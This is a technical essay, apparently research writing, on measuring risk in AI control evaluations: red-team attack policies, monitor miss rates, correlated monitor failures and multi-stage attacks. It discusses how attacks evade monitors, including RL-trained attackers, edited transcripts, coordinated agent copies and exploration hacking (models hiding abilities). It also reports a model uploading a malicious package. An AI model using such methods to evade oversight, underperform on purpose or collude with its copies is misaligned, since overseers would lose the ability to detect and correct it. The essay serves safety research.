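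Singh proves that this monitor limits the number of violations above a chosen reference rate, and that the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. With a reference rate of 16.8% and a 5% allowance for false alarms, the limit for a million tasks is about 3,000 violations above that rate. This guarantee is useful when each violation does modest harm, but a single successful attack is enough for a catastrophe. The guarantee also requires a reliable record of every violation, which a developer lacks when attacks succeed undetected.

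### Many attacks at once

Continued monitoring protects a long deployment because catching one attack prevents later ones. If 20 attacks start before reviewers finish checking any of them, a catch comes too late to prevent the others. With s = 0.05, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%, compared with 10% if the model makes its attacks one at a time. The safeguards will almost certainly catch at least one of the 20, so the developer will learn that the model is hostile, but usually after the harm has happened.

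More generally, suppose the model attacks in batches of k, and the developer shuts it down after any batch that includes a catch. If every attack in a batch fails silently, the model tries another batch. The risk over a long deployment is then:

(1 − (1 − s)^k)/(1 − (1 − s − c)^k)

The numerator is the probability that a batch includes at least one success, and the denominator is the probability that it includes at least one decisive attack. For k = 1, the formula reduces to s/(s + c).

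| Attacks in each batch | Risk at the 75/25 mix | Risk if all attacks are on login tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 48.4% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 40.2% | 79.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 95.1% |

These figures treat the attacks in a batch as independent. If they all exploit the same weakness, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one success will be lower.

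Evaluators can estimate the largest possible batch from the company's records. The example deployment has about one suitable task a day, so 20 could be open together only if tasks lasted for weeks or the model could delay its work. A company that ran 100 times as many tasks a day would have about 100 suitable ones, so batches of 20 would be quite possible.

The model's copies would also have to act at about the same time. Developers may try to prevent this by isolating the copies, but in the Hugging Face incident, supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate. METR counted about 1,200 agents on their main message board, and roughly 700 of them were taking part in the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. They were collaborating on one operation instead of making 700 separate attempts, so the batch formula doesn't describe what they did. But the incident shows that evaluators cannot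 assume copies will act separately just because the developer meant to isolate them.

### Reporting the worst policy

Because the model's strategy is uncertain, control evaluators usually test several attack policies and report the highest risk. If the safeguards hold against the worst policy, evaluators don't have to predict which one the model would follow. For the choice between firewall and login tasks, this requires no new runs. The risk is always highest when the model attacks only the riskier type of task, so the evaluators would report 43.8%. This estimate is less precise than the 10% because it is based on only 64 decisive attacks. Its standard error is 6.2 percentage points, and its 95% interval is about 32–56%.

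The highest of several estimates tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how people who choose the option with the best estimated value are disappointed on average. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) notes the same effect when researchers train several statistical models and report the best result. Similarly, the attackers in the policy with the highest measured risk were likely lucky in the test.

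Suppose the red team tries five policies, each with a true risk of 10%. The evaluators run separate attacks for each policy, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the reported risk will average about 12.2%, or 2.2 points too high. With 20 policies, it would be 3.5 points too high. The bias is smaller if one policy is clearly riskier than the others, because luck then has less influence on which estimate is highest.

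A developer might accept this error as a margin of safety, but it can distort comparisons. If evaluators test one set of safeguards with five policies and an equally good set with 20, the second will look about 1.3 points worse. They can remove most of the bias by running the worst policy again and reporting only the new results. The new estimate is right on average for that policy, though another policy may be slightly worse. Smith and Winkler instead propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what the evaluators expected beforehand. If the evaluators expected risks around 10%, and thought the true risks varied between policies about as much as the sampling error, they would reduce the highest estimate from 14% to 12%.

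The bias becomes much larger if the evaluators search for the worst individual task. Suppose all 25 login tasks are equally vulnerable, and the evaluators attack each one eight times. There is a 99% chance that, purely by luck, at least one task will have successes and no catches, which gives a measured risk of 100%. The evaluators would need new runs on that task before concluding that they had found a real weakness.

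The evaluators can also average the risk over policies. If they think the model is equally likely to follow the 75/25 policy or to attack only login tasks, the overall risk is the average of 10% and 43.8%, or 26.9%. They can average the risks directly here because the model follows a single policy for the whole deployment. The result depends on the probability they assign to each policy, and they have little evidence for choosing these probabilities.

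Neither the average nor the maximum accounts for a policy that the evaluators didn't think of. If all five policies had kept to the 75/25 split and varied only the method of attack, the evaluators would report a risk of about 12.2% on average, while a model that attacked only login tasks would create a risk of 43.8%. Four times as many runs would halve the upward bias of 2.2 points, but the evaluators would still not have tested a policy of attacking only login tasks.

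## Whether the red team's attacks are a fair substitute for the model's own

The weights correct for which tasks the model attacks, but not for the possibility that the deployed model would attack the same tasks in a different way. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes the red team as constructing "substitutes for subversive models", and the accuracy of the risk estimate depends on how closely the substitute's attacks match those the deployed model would make.

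Suppose the deployed model hides its changes better than the simulated model did, so twice as many of its attacks succeed and the safeguards catch fewer. The success rate rises from 2% to 4% for firewall attacks and from 14% to 28% for login attacks. The averages become s = 0.10 and c = 0.40, and the true risk is 20%. The evaluators still report 10%, because the model attacks the same tasks as before, so the weights stay at 1.5 and 0.5.

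The evaluators could in principle weight whole transcripts instead of tasks, but only if they knew how likely the deployed model was to produce each one, and nobody has observed the hostile model. Griffin and colleagues point out that the real model, given its ordinary instructions, may be arbitrarily unlikely to produce a red team's transcripts.

### Four sources of attacks, one monitor

Griffin and colleagues measured how much the choice of substitute matters. In their imagined deployment, Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights are public, works as an agent writing infrastructure code inside an AI company. OpenAI's former production monitor, which runs on GPT-5.4, reads both the agent's reasoning and its actions.

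The researchers kept the monitor and the 30 pairs of main and side tasks fixed, and changed only how they produced the attacks. They used basic written instructions, instructions improved over two rounds, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), and edits to the transcripts of completed attacks. They developed all the attacks against substitute monitors, without feedback from the GPT-5.4 monitor. The table shows how often the monitor missed attacks that completed their side task. Every column except the last is for the cloud-configuration setting.

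| Source of attacks | Before optimisation | Highest miss rate | 95% interval | Highest in LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | – | 0.5% | 0.0–1.9% | 0.0% |
| Improved instructions | 0.5% | 6.4% | 2.6–11.1% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 20.8% | 12.5–29.6% | 0.7% |
| Transcript editing | 0.3% | 23.0% | 10.8–36.8% | 16.2% |

If every unflagged attack did the harm and every flag came in time to prevent it, there would be no silent failures. The miss rate would then be s and the rest would be c, so the catastrophe risk, s/(s + c), would equal the miss rate. Under these assumptions, reinforcement learning alone raises the risk from 0.5% to 20.8%, and transcript editing raises it to 23.0%.

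The exact factor is uncertain because the low figure is based on very few misses. But even if the true rate were 1.9% for basic instructions and only 12.5% for reinforcement learning, the risk would differ more than sixfold. The intervals for reinforcement learning and transcript editing overlap heavily, so the results don't show which produces attacks that are harder to detect.

Some attacks fail at their side task, and the monitor may flag those too. Griffin and colleagues therefore also report undetected successes as a share of all successes plus flagged failures. If every flag counts as a catch, this share equals s/(s + c), the risk over a long deployment. It is 0.4% for the better of the two basic instructions, 5.4% for the improved instructions and 17.5% for reinforcement learning, so the fortyfold difference remains. The share can't be calculated for the edited transcripts, because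 they all came from successful attacks.

The averages also hide large differences between side tasks. When the side task was to remove the rule requiring a hardware key at login, the monitor missed 74.1% of the edited transcripts and none of the attacks from reinforcement learning. When it was to open restricted parts of the network to the internet, the monitor missed none of the edited transcripts and 33.3% of the reinforcement learning attacks. Taking the higher of the two rates for each of the five side tasks with enough data gives an average of about 42%. That figure is probably too high, because each rate comes from 30 or fewer attacks and picking the higher one favours rates that are high by chance. Still, a model that could choose its method to suit the task might evade the monitor considerably more often than either average suggests.

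The attacks also transferred poorly to another setting. In LinuxArena, the monitor missed less than 1% of attacks produced with instructions and training developed on cloud configuration, but its miss rate reached 16.2% on transcripts edited specifically for LinuxArena. An evaluator who had only the transferred attacks could easily have concluded that the monitor was almost perfect there. When the monitor used Qwen 3.8, it missed even attacks from basic instructions 8.3% of the time in LinuxArena, but never in cloud configuration.

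The researchers' optimisation had limited success for several weeks before they found three separate ways to raise the miss rate. A red team with a shorter schedule would have reported 0.5%, and a correctly calculated interval with an upper bound of 1.9%.

### What a miss rate is evidence for

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the procedure used to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate for the same model.

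Griffin and colleagues conclude that evaluators who use a miss rate as evidence about deployment need a "legitimacy argument", an explicit case for why the substitute attacks are informative. A developer who finds rates from 0.5% to 23.0% and wants to claim that the true rate is near 0.5% has to explain why attacks produced with basic instructions resemble a real attack more closely than edited transcripts do. A developer who finds only low rates has to argue that no untried method would have produced a higher one, which would have been wrong during the weeks of limited success.

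The way a red team produces attacks can also leave artefacts, which are features a real attack need not have. For example, evaluators often tell the simulated model to complete a "side task", then remove this instruction before the monitor reads the transcript. The model tends to repeat the phrase in its reasoning, and the monitor often quotes it when flagging the attack. If a real attacker would never use the phrase, the measured miss rate is too low.

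Removing the instruction can also make attacks harder to catch. In some transcripts, the simulated model acted as if the user had asked for the side task. The monitor sometimes classified this as an honest mistake caused by a hallucinated request and didn't flag the attack. Such a miss is informative only if the deployed model would make the same kind of mistake.

In a real incident, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software, while repeatedly describing its environment as simulated. According to Anthropic, the model was taking a cybersecurity evaluation whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Griffin and colleagues report that when Anthropic later ran its monitoring on the record, the monitoring flagged about 1% of the actions when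 the model's reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed.

These are shares of individual actions, so they cannot go directly into the risk formula. But the model's reasoning changed the flag rate by a factor of about 50, as large as the differences between sources of attacks. Griffin and colleagues knew of no published attack policy that had produced this form of reasoning. A red team could have removed every artefact it knew about without testing for this reasoning.

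### Why the estimate might be too high

Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that the red team's attacks only need to be at least as likely to succeed as the model's own, as long as the developer hasn't simply patched the particular weaknesses the red team found.

The red team can plan for months, knows the safeguards, and can learn from failed attempts. A deployed model lacks some of these advantages, since it may have to decide on an attack in the middle of a task, with incomplete knowledge of the safeguards and little or no practice. Greenblatt and Shlegeris add that if the red team finds it hard to bring out one of the model's abilities, the model may also find it hard to use. In its textbook, CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, concludes from the red team's advantages that even human red teams can devise attacks that "likely upper-bound" what a scheming model could do.

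In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris lists the assumptions behind this approach, including that the model knows exactly which safeguards are in use, that all its copies follow one coordinated strategy, and that it can attack at a precise rate such as 0.01%. Safeguards that are good enough under these assumptions are also good enough against a model that lacks some of these abilities.

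Shlegeris's evaluation assumes that the model is excellent at planning attacks, but measures its skill at carrying them out. The red team may study the deployment's tasks and practise against the monitor, but it doesn't see the particular tasks in the final test. The simulated model has to adapt its attack to those tasks, and the evaluators record how often it succeeds.

Griffin and colleagues' results mostly concern how well the attacker executes its attacks. Training the attacker raised the miss rate from 0.5% to 20.8% on the same tasks and with the same monitor. Assuming perfect coordination or a perfectly chosen attack rate would not have corrected the 0.5% figure. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect the red team to train the attacker with expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning, so an evaluation that uses only basic instructions doesn't meet the conditions of their argument.

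Training can also exaggerate the danger. Redwood Research warns that an evaluation may teach the model new skills instead of revealing those it already has. The final attacker in the reinforcement learning experiment had made about 22,000 practice attempts with feedback, far more than a deployed model could make without being caught. The edited transcripts are even less realistic, because the researchers never carried out the edited actions and relied on another model to judge whether the side task would still have succeeded. Some may therefore describe attacks that would fail in practice.

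The talk *AI Control Safety Cases* objects that such generous assumptions can lead developers to build unnecessarily expensive safeguards. It describes safeguards that withstand the best attacks known to humans as overly conservative, especially early on, and looks for a tighter bound. Shlegeris has also become less enthusiastic about the conservative assumptions, mainly because he doubts that AI companies will produce the clear safety cases these assumptions were meant to support. He still thinks about half of control research should use them.

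The true rate could also be higher than the measured 23.0%. The researchers never optimised attacks directly against the GPT-5.4 monitor, and their agent was less capable than the model behind it. In most deployments of leading models, the agent is at least as capable as its monitor.

According to Griffin and colleagues, a developer can dismiss a high miss rate as unrealistic if the red team has very generous conditions, but a low miss rate is poor evidence that the evaluation was conservative if the red team lacks them. Developers could reduce the temptation to explain away bad results by deciding before the test which sources of attacks will count, though they would still have to justify that decision.

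### Knowing when the red team has done enough

Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest plotting the red team's success against time spent and estimating where the curve will level off. They also recommend using several independent red teams and tying their pay to finding attacks that work.

The 2026 results show that such a curve can be misleading. For several weeks it would have been almost flat near zero. After training began to work, GPT-5.4's miss rate on the reinforcement learning attacks rose from 5.1% to 11.6% and 20.4%, then only to 20.8%, which looks like a limit. But over the same final stage of training, the miss rate for the monitor running on Qwen 3.8 rose from 13.8% to 20.4%, so the attacker was still improving against that monitor, though the improvement barely carried over to GPT-5.4. The apparent limit may therefore reflect how well attacks transfer between monitors rather than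 how good the attacker could become.

In a discussion of *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, a sceptic asks how a red team could be 99.9% sure, and not just 70% sure, that it had caught everything. The difference has a large effect on the risk. Suppose the measured risk is 0.5%, but would be 20.8% if the red team had overlooked a better form of attack. With 70% confidence that it hasn't, the overall risk is:

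0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 20.8% = 6.6%

About 95% of this comes from the possibility of an overlooked attack. With 99.9% confidence, the overall risk would be 0.52%.

### A model that holds back

The red team usually has to build its attacker from the untrusted model. If that model is hostile, it has a reason to attack badly during the evaluation so that the safeguards look sufficient. The red team can make the model attack, but it also has to get the model to attack as well as it can.

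Reinforcement learning may fail to elicit a model's best attacks because it can reinforce only actions that the model tries. A model could deliberately avoid trying those attacks, a tactic that researchers call exploration hacking. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledged this possibility in 2024 and proposed adding supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good attacks. This would work only if the model cannot also resist supervised training.

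Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since tested the tactic directly in *Exploration Hacking*, though not with attacks on a monitor. They trained versions of the model Qwen3-14B to hide abilities. One version wrote faulty code when a task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 20% of the tests on those tasks, compared with about 65% on tasks without the sign. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the hidden ability when they had trained the habit only weakly, but performance on the affected tasks barely changed when they had trained it strongly.

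Supervised fine-tuning worked much better. After about 100 training steps on good examples, even the strongly trained version performed as well on the affected tasks as on the others. The examples came from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which suggests that red teams do not need a demonstrator as capable as the model under test. Monitors could also reliably distinguish the models that held back from weaker models performing at full ability.

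Jang and colleagues call these results "encouraging but expected". Their models reasoned openly about underperforming, and had learned to do so through narrow training that further training could easily reverse. A model that developed the habit on its own might be harder to detect or correct. They also found that current leading models can reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they have enough information about their training, but mostly lack a tendency to act on that reasoning.

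Evaluators can check their training procedure with a positive control, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes as a reference model known to have the ability in question. Suppose they build models with a hidden ability to attack, and the procedure brings it out in 90% of them. They then apply it to the untrusted model and find nothing. If they had thought it equally likely that the model did or didn't have the ability, the probability that it does falls from 50% to:

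0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 9%

This assumes that the procedure never makes a model appear to have the ability when it doesn't. If the untrusted model recognises the evaluation and resists better than the reference models did, so that the procedure would work only half the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability only to 33%. A success also has to be checked by giving the same training to models without the ability. If they then attack just as well, the training has taught them the skill, and the success is not evidence of what the untrusted model could do beforehand.

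### Methods that people would not think of

Demonstrations can elicit only the kinds of attack that the demonstrators can recognise or produce. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that a model might succeed by methods very different from a person's. Such methods would be hard to elicit, because they wouldn't appear in human examples and the model could avoid them during reinforcement learning. They might also be unusually effective, because developers design monitors and train reviewers with familiar attacks in mind.

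Greenblatt and Shlegeris think this is somewhat unlikely to be a serious problem for the first models that need control. To test for it, they suggest giving only the red team access to specialists with an unusual approach to hacking, or telling the simulated model about an invented software weakness that the defenders don't know. If the safeguards withstand several such surprises, that is some evidence that they would withstand others.

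The argument that the red team has more time also depends on preventing the model from planning attacks during its other work. In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example, the deployment does the equivalent of 200,000 person-years of work. If the model could secretly use 0.1% of that effort for planning, it would have 200 person-years, while the evaluation's budget, a tenth of the deployment's, would cover only about 100 person-years of human labour. They therefore treat limits on hidden planning as a requirement for the method, and would look for such limits by examining what the model can store or pass between its copies.

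The PyPI incident suggests that unexpected failures can happen without superhuman ability. The model's mistaken description of its surroundings was simple, but evaluators learned only afterwards how it affected monitoring. Suppose one in ten of a deployed model's attacks had an untested feature like this, and that half of those attacks succeeded and the safeguards caught a tenth of them. With the usual rates for the other attacks, s would be 0.095 and c would be 0.415. The risk would be 18.6% instead of 10%, but the evaluators' 400 runs would give the same results because none of them included the feature.

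## Whether monitors fail independently

An attack with a feature that the red team never tried might get past one monitor, but a second monitor might still catch it. The estimates so far have treated the safeguards as a single system. Evaluators can validly measure each safeguard separately and multiply their failure rates only if the safeguards fail independently. They may be tempted to multiply anyway, because it gives very small probabilities from a few hundred runs. Evaluators can also assume independence between the stages of a long attack, or between successive attacks.

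### Two monitors that read the same attack

Suppose two monitors score every transcript, and reviewers audit any transcript that either monitor scores above its threshold. Each monitor misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss the same attack 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. Knight and Leveson (1986) explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that software engineers hoped for the same gain from running several versions of a program side by side, because the chance that independent versions all fail is the product of their failure rates.

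Independence means that knowing the first monitor missed an attack tells the evaluators nothing about whether the second one did. If each monitor misses a share u of attacks, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

u² + ρu(1 − u)

If each monitor misses an attack with probability u = 0.10 and their misses have correlation ρ = 0.3, both miss it with probability 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%. The second monitor then misses 37% of the attacks that the first one missed, instead of the 10% it would miss if they failed independently. If there were no silent failures or late detections, the catastrophe risk would also be 3.7% instead of 1%.

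The evaluators also have to measure the miss rates at thresholds that flag no more transcripts than the developer can audit. If two monitors each flag 0.5% of honest work and never flag the same transcript, a million tasks produce 10,000 audits, compared with 5,000 for one monitor. To get back to 5,000, the developer would have to raise both thresholds, and each monitor would then miss more attacks.

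### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program, which students at two American universities wrote separately. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They ran all 27 versions on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

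The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Students at both universities had made some of the same mistakes. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which it could do by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. A different mistake appeared in four versions but made two or more of them fail together only eight times, so counting shared mistakes doesn't show how often versions fail together.

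The experiment involved one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently. Supporters of the technique disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a model of why separately written programs might fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ², and the average over all inputs is:

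(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose two monitors fail independently on any particular attack, and each misses 59.3% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 4.5% of the rest. Each monitor misses 10% of attacks overall, and both miss 3.7%, so their misses have a correlation of 0.3. In practice, evaluators would struggle to calculate the joint miss rate this way. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because its parameters are difficult to estimate.

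A model that used only the hardest tenth of attacks would get past both monitors 35% of the time, but the monitors' misses within that group would be uncorrelated. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation might conclude that the monitors had become more useful as a pair. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a similar pattern among language model judges. When the judges fail on a vulnerable subgroup of items, the average correlation of their errors can drop while wrong majorities become more common.

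Two monitors can also miss the same attack less often than independence predicts. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the earlier model to program versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own hard inputs, so the covariance between the two kinds of difficulty replaces the variance in the formula, and a covariance can be negative. Suppose one monitor misses 18% of firewall-type attacks and 2% of login-type attacks, the other has the opposite weakness, and the two types are equally common. Each monitor misses 10% of attacks overall, so independence predicts that both will miss 1%. If their misses are independent within each type, both miss only 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36%.

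### Errors that language models share

Monitors built on language models might fail together because developers train the models on similar data in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models on 14,042. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs.

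Buying monitors from two companies may provide less protection than it seems to. Two models in the study came from different companies and had no publicly known connection, but they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

These agreement rates don't translate directly into joint miss rates, because two monitors that miss the same attack have necessarily given the same wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is closer to what evaluators need. It takes the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance, and divides it by the most that such agreement could be:

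(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The two monitors with correlated misses agree on 87.4% of attacks, because both miss 3.7% and both catch 83.7%. Independent monitors with the same miss rates would agree on 82%. The measure divides the excess agreement, 0.054, by the largest excess possible, 0.18, which gives 0.3, the same as the correlation. For questions with several options, Goel and colleagues also account for which wrong answers the models give and with what probability.

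One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If a developer replaces two weak monitors with two strong ones, each should miss fewer attacks, but the second strong monitor may add less to the first than the second weak one did.

A monitor may also share blind spots with the model it watches. When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study used exam questions and involved no sabotage, so the effect on monitoring is uncertain.

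Some studies report correlations between the sizes of models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and their errors had a correlation of 0.59. That correlation makes 30 estimates from different models about as informative as 1.65 independent ones, compared with about 1.08 for 30 estimates from a single model.

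If two monitors' misses were as correlated as these forecasting and estimation errors, the joint miss rate would be 6.3% at a correlation of 0.59 and 7.9% at 0.77. However, these errors are poor evidence about monitors, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, while a monitor's task is to find evidence that may be in the transcript.

Direct evidence on monitors is scarcer. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that AI monitors, including ones built on frontier models, tend to be fooled together when they read the same evidence. By contrast, *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between the decisions of a language-model monitor and those of a simple word-counting classifier on a set of honest and sabotaged programs. But the monitor did little better than chance on that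 set, and near-random decisions will be uncorrelated with almost anything.

The benefit of using several monitors also depends on how the developer combines their outputs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on a question, they usually chose the same wrong answer. A developer who audits everything that any monitor flags can catch attacks that only one monitor detects, but will also get more false alarms. Auditing only what a majority flags may work less well than using the best monitor alone.

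### Three or more monitors

With more than two monitors, even a perfectly measured correlation between each pair doesn't determine how often all of them miss the same attack. The table compares two situations in which each monitor misses 10% of attacks and each pair has a correlation of 0.3. In the first, a tenth of attacks are harder for every monitor, as before. In the second, 3.2% of attacks get past every monitor, and each monitor independently misses 7% of the rest.

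| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of attacks are harder | All miss, if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.05% | 3.2% |

Evaluators who tested the monitors in pairs could not tell the last two columns apart. But with ten monitors, the joint miss rate is about 60 times higher if the monitors share a blind spot. Adding more monitors would hardly lower that rate, because the 3.2% of attacks in the blind spot would get past the new monitors too.

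Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for such shared failures in 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 gave wrong answers to 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model predicted 2.1% using only the average correlation between pairs, and 2.3% using each pair's correlation. The prediction from the average correlation matched the observed rate for two language models, but the gap grew as Chen added more. With only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%.

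The format of the questions affected how often all the models failed together. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, there were essentially none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Multiple-choice questions give each model some chance of guessing correctly, so in a large group at least one usually does.

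A monitor that flagged transcripts at random within an audit budget of 0.5% would catch only 0.5% of attacks. Ten such monitors guessing independently would together catch about 5% of attacks, but they would also flag about 5% of honest work. Because guessing helps so little when the budget is small, the free-answer results are probably a better guide to monitoring, although neither experiment involved attacks.

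### The stages of a long attack

Some attacks need several steps to succeed. For example, the model might have to get access to a server, change a file on it, and then keep the change in place until the next software release. A full run could take days, so evaluators may test each step separately, starting from a state in which the earlier steps have already succeeded.

Suppose the simulated model gets through each of three stages undetected 20% of the time. If the stages are independent, it gets through all three 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But suppose half of the attacks are good enough to pass each stage 40% of the time, and the other half never pass any. Each stage still has an average pass rate of 20%, but the true success rate is:

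0.5 × 0.4³ = 3.2%

With a catch rate of 45% in both cases, the risk over a long deployment is 6.6% instead of 1.7%.

Multiplying the stages' pass rates gives the wrong answer here because the first stage removes all the poor attacks. The attacks that reach the second stage all come from the better half and have a 40% chance of passing it. If the evaluators test the second stage on a fresh mixture of good and poor attacks, they measure 20%.

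The evaluators can avoid this error by starting each stage from the states that successful attacks left behind. The pass rates would then be 20%, 40% and 40%, and their product is the correct 3.2%. With 400 attacks at the first stage, about 80 would survive. The evaluators could copy each surviving state five times to get 400 runs of the second stage, although these would provide less information than 400 runs that each started from a separate attack.

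The starting state has to include everything that could affect the later stages. If an attack passed the first stage by making an unusual change, the monitor should still see that change when it scores the second stage. A monitor that reads only the second part of a transcript might miss an attack it would have caught by comparing the two parts.

Separate tests can also overestimate the risk. Suppose an attack has two stages and the model has two methods of attack. One method passes the first stage 40% of the time but never the second, and the other does the reverse. If the model uses the methods equally often, each stage has a pass rate of 20%, and multiplying these gives an estimated success rate of 4%. But no attack can succeed unless the model changes methods between stages.

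### From one attack to the next

The risk formula also treats successive attacks as independent. The 10% risk in the worked example assumes that each attack has a 75% chance of being on a firewall task and a 25% chance of being on a login task, whatever came before. Now suppose the company uses the model in only one of two departments, and the evaluators don't know which. One department has only firewall tasks and the other has only login tasks, with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of firewall tasks. The risk is then:

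0.75 × 3.6% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 13.6%

On average, the model still makes three-quarters of its attacks on firewall tasks, but each deployment now has only one type of task. In the mixed deployment, a firewall attack would often expose the model before any login attack succeeded, but a department with only login tasks doesn't have that protection.

A persistent difference between attack types doesn't always raise the risk. Suppose the undetected success rates are still 2% for firewall attacks and 14% for login attacks, but the safeguards catch 45% of both. The risk in a mixed deployment is again 10%. If each deployment has only one type, the risk averages 9.1%. A persistent difference raises the risk when the more dangerous type of attack fails silently more often than the other type, and lowers it when the more dangerous type fails silently less often.

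Dependence between attacks can lower the risk further if the developer needs several catches before shutting the model down. Suppose the developer needs three, every attack that the monitor misses succeeds, and every flag counts as a catch. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each attack, the risk is 27.1%, as in the earlier case with three catches. If there is instead a 10% chance that the monitor misses every attack and a 90% chance that it catches every attack, the risk is only 10%, because no attack succeeds unless the monitor misses them all.

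Real monitors probably lie between these extremes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured an automatic checker's errors on eight attempts by a small language model at each task. The errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight attempts were about as informative as 1.7 independent ones. If a monitor's misses had the same correlation across attacks, and its miss rate varied between deployments according to a beta distribution (a standard choice for an unknown probability), the risk with three catches would be about 17%. Each group of eight attempts was at the same task, so results might be less correlated for attacks on different tasks.

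The probability is lower, but the outcomes are worse when the monitor does fail. A monitor that can't detect the attacks would miss the second and third as well as the first, and the developer might not learn of any of them. Catastrophe risk doesn't reflect this difference because it is only the probability that an attack succeeds before the developer shuts the model down.

Evaluators cannot learn how often a monitor will be blind by testing it under a single set of conditions. For example, suppose the monitor misses every attack when a company's logging system is set up in a certain way, which happens in 10% of deployments. If the evaluators run all 400 attacks with one logging setup, they have a 90% chance of seeing no misses. The usual upper bound of 0.75% on the miss rate would then be much too low, because the 400 attacks provide only one observation of the logging setup. The evaluators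 would need to test at least 29 randomly chosen setups, and find no blindness in any, to be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of setups cause it.

### Counting joint misses

The most direct way to measure how often several monitors fail together is to run them on the same attacks and count the attacks they all miss. The transcripts of the upsampled attacks are suitable for this, and scoring them with another monitor takes far less compute than running new attacks. The table shows a hypothetical result for two monitors on 200 attacks of each type. As before, firewall attacks have a weight of 1.5 and login attacks 0.5.

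| | Type A | Type B | Weighted total | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor misses | 14 | 38 | 40 | 10% |
| Second monitor misses | 16 | 32 | 40 | 10% |
| Both miss | 4 | 18 | 15 | 3.75% |

Each monitor misses 10% of attacks, so if they failed independently, both would miss 1% of attacks, a weighted total of four instead of 15. The measured joint miss rate of 3.75% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.0–5.5%. Even this fairly small test can therefore rule out a rate of 1%.

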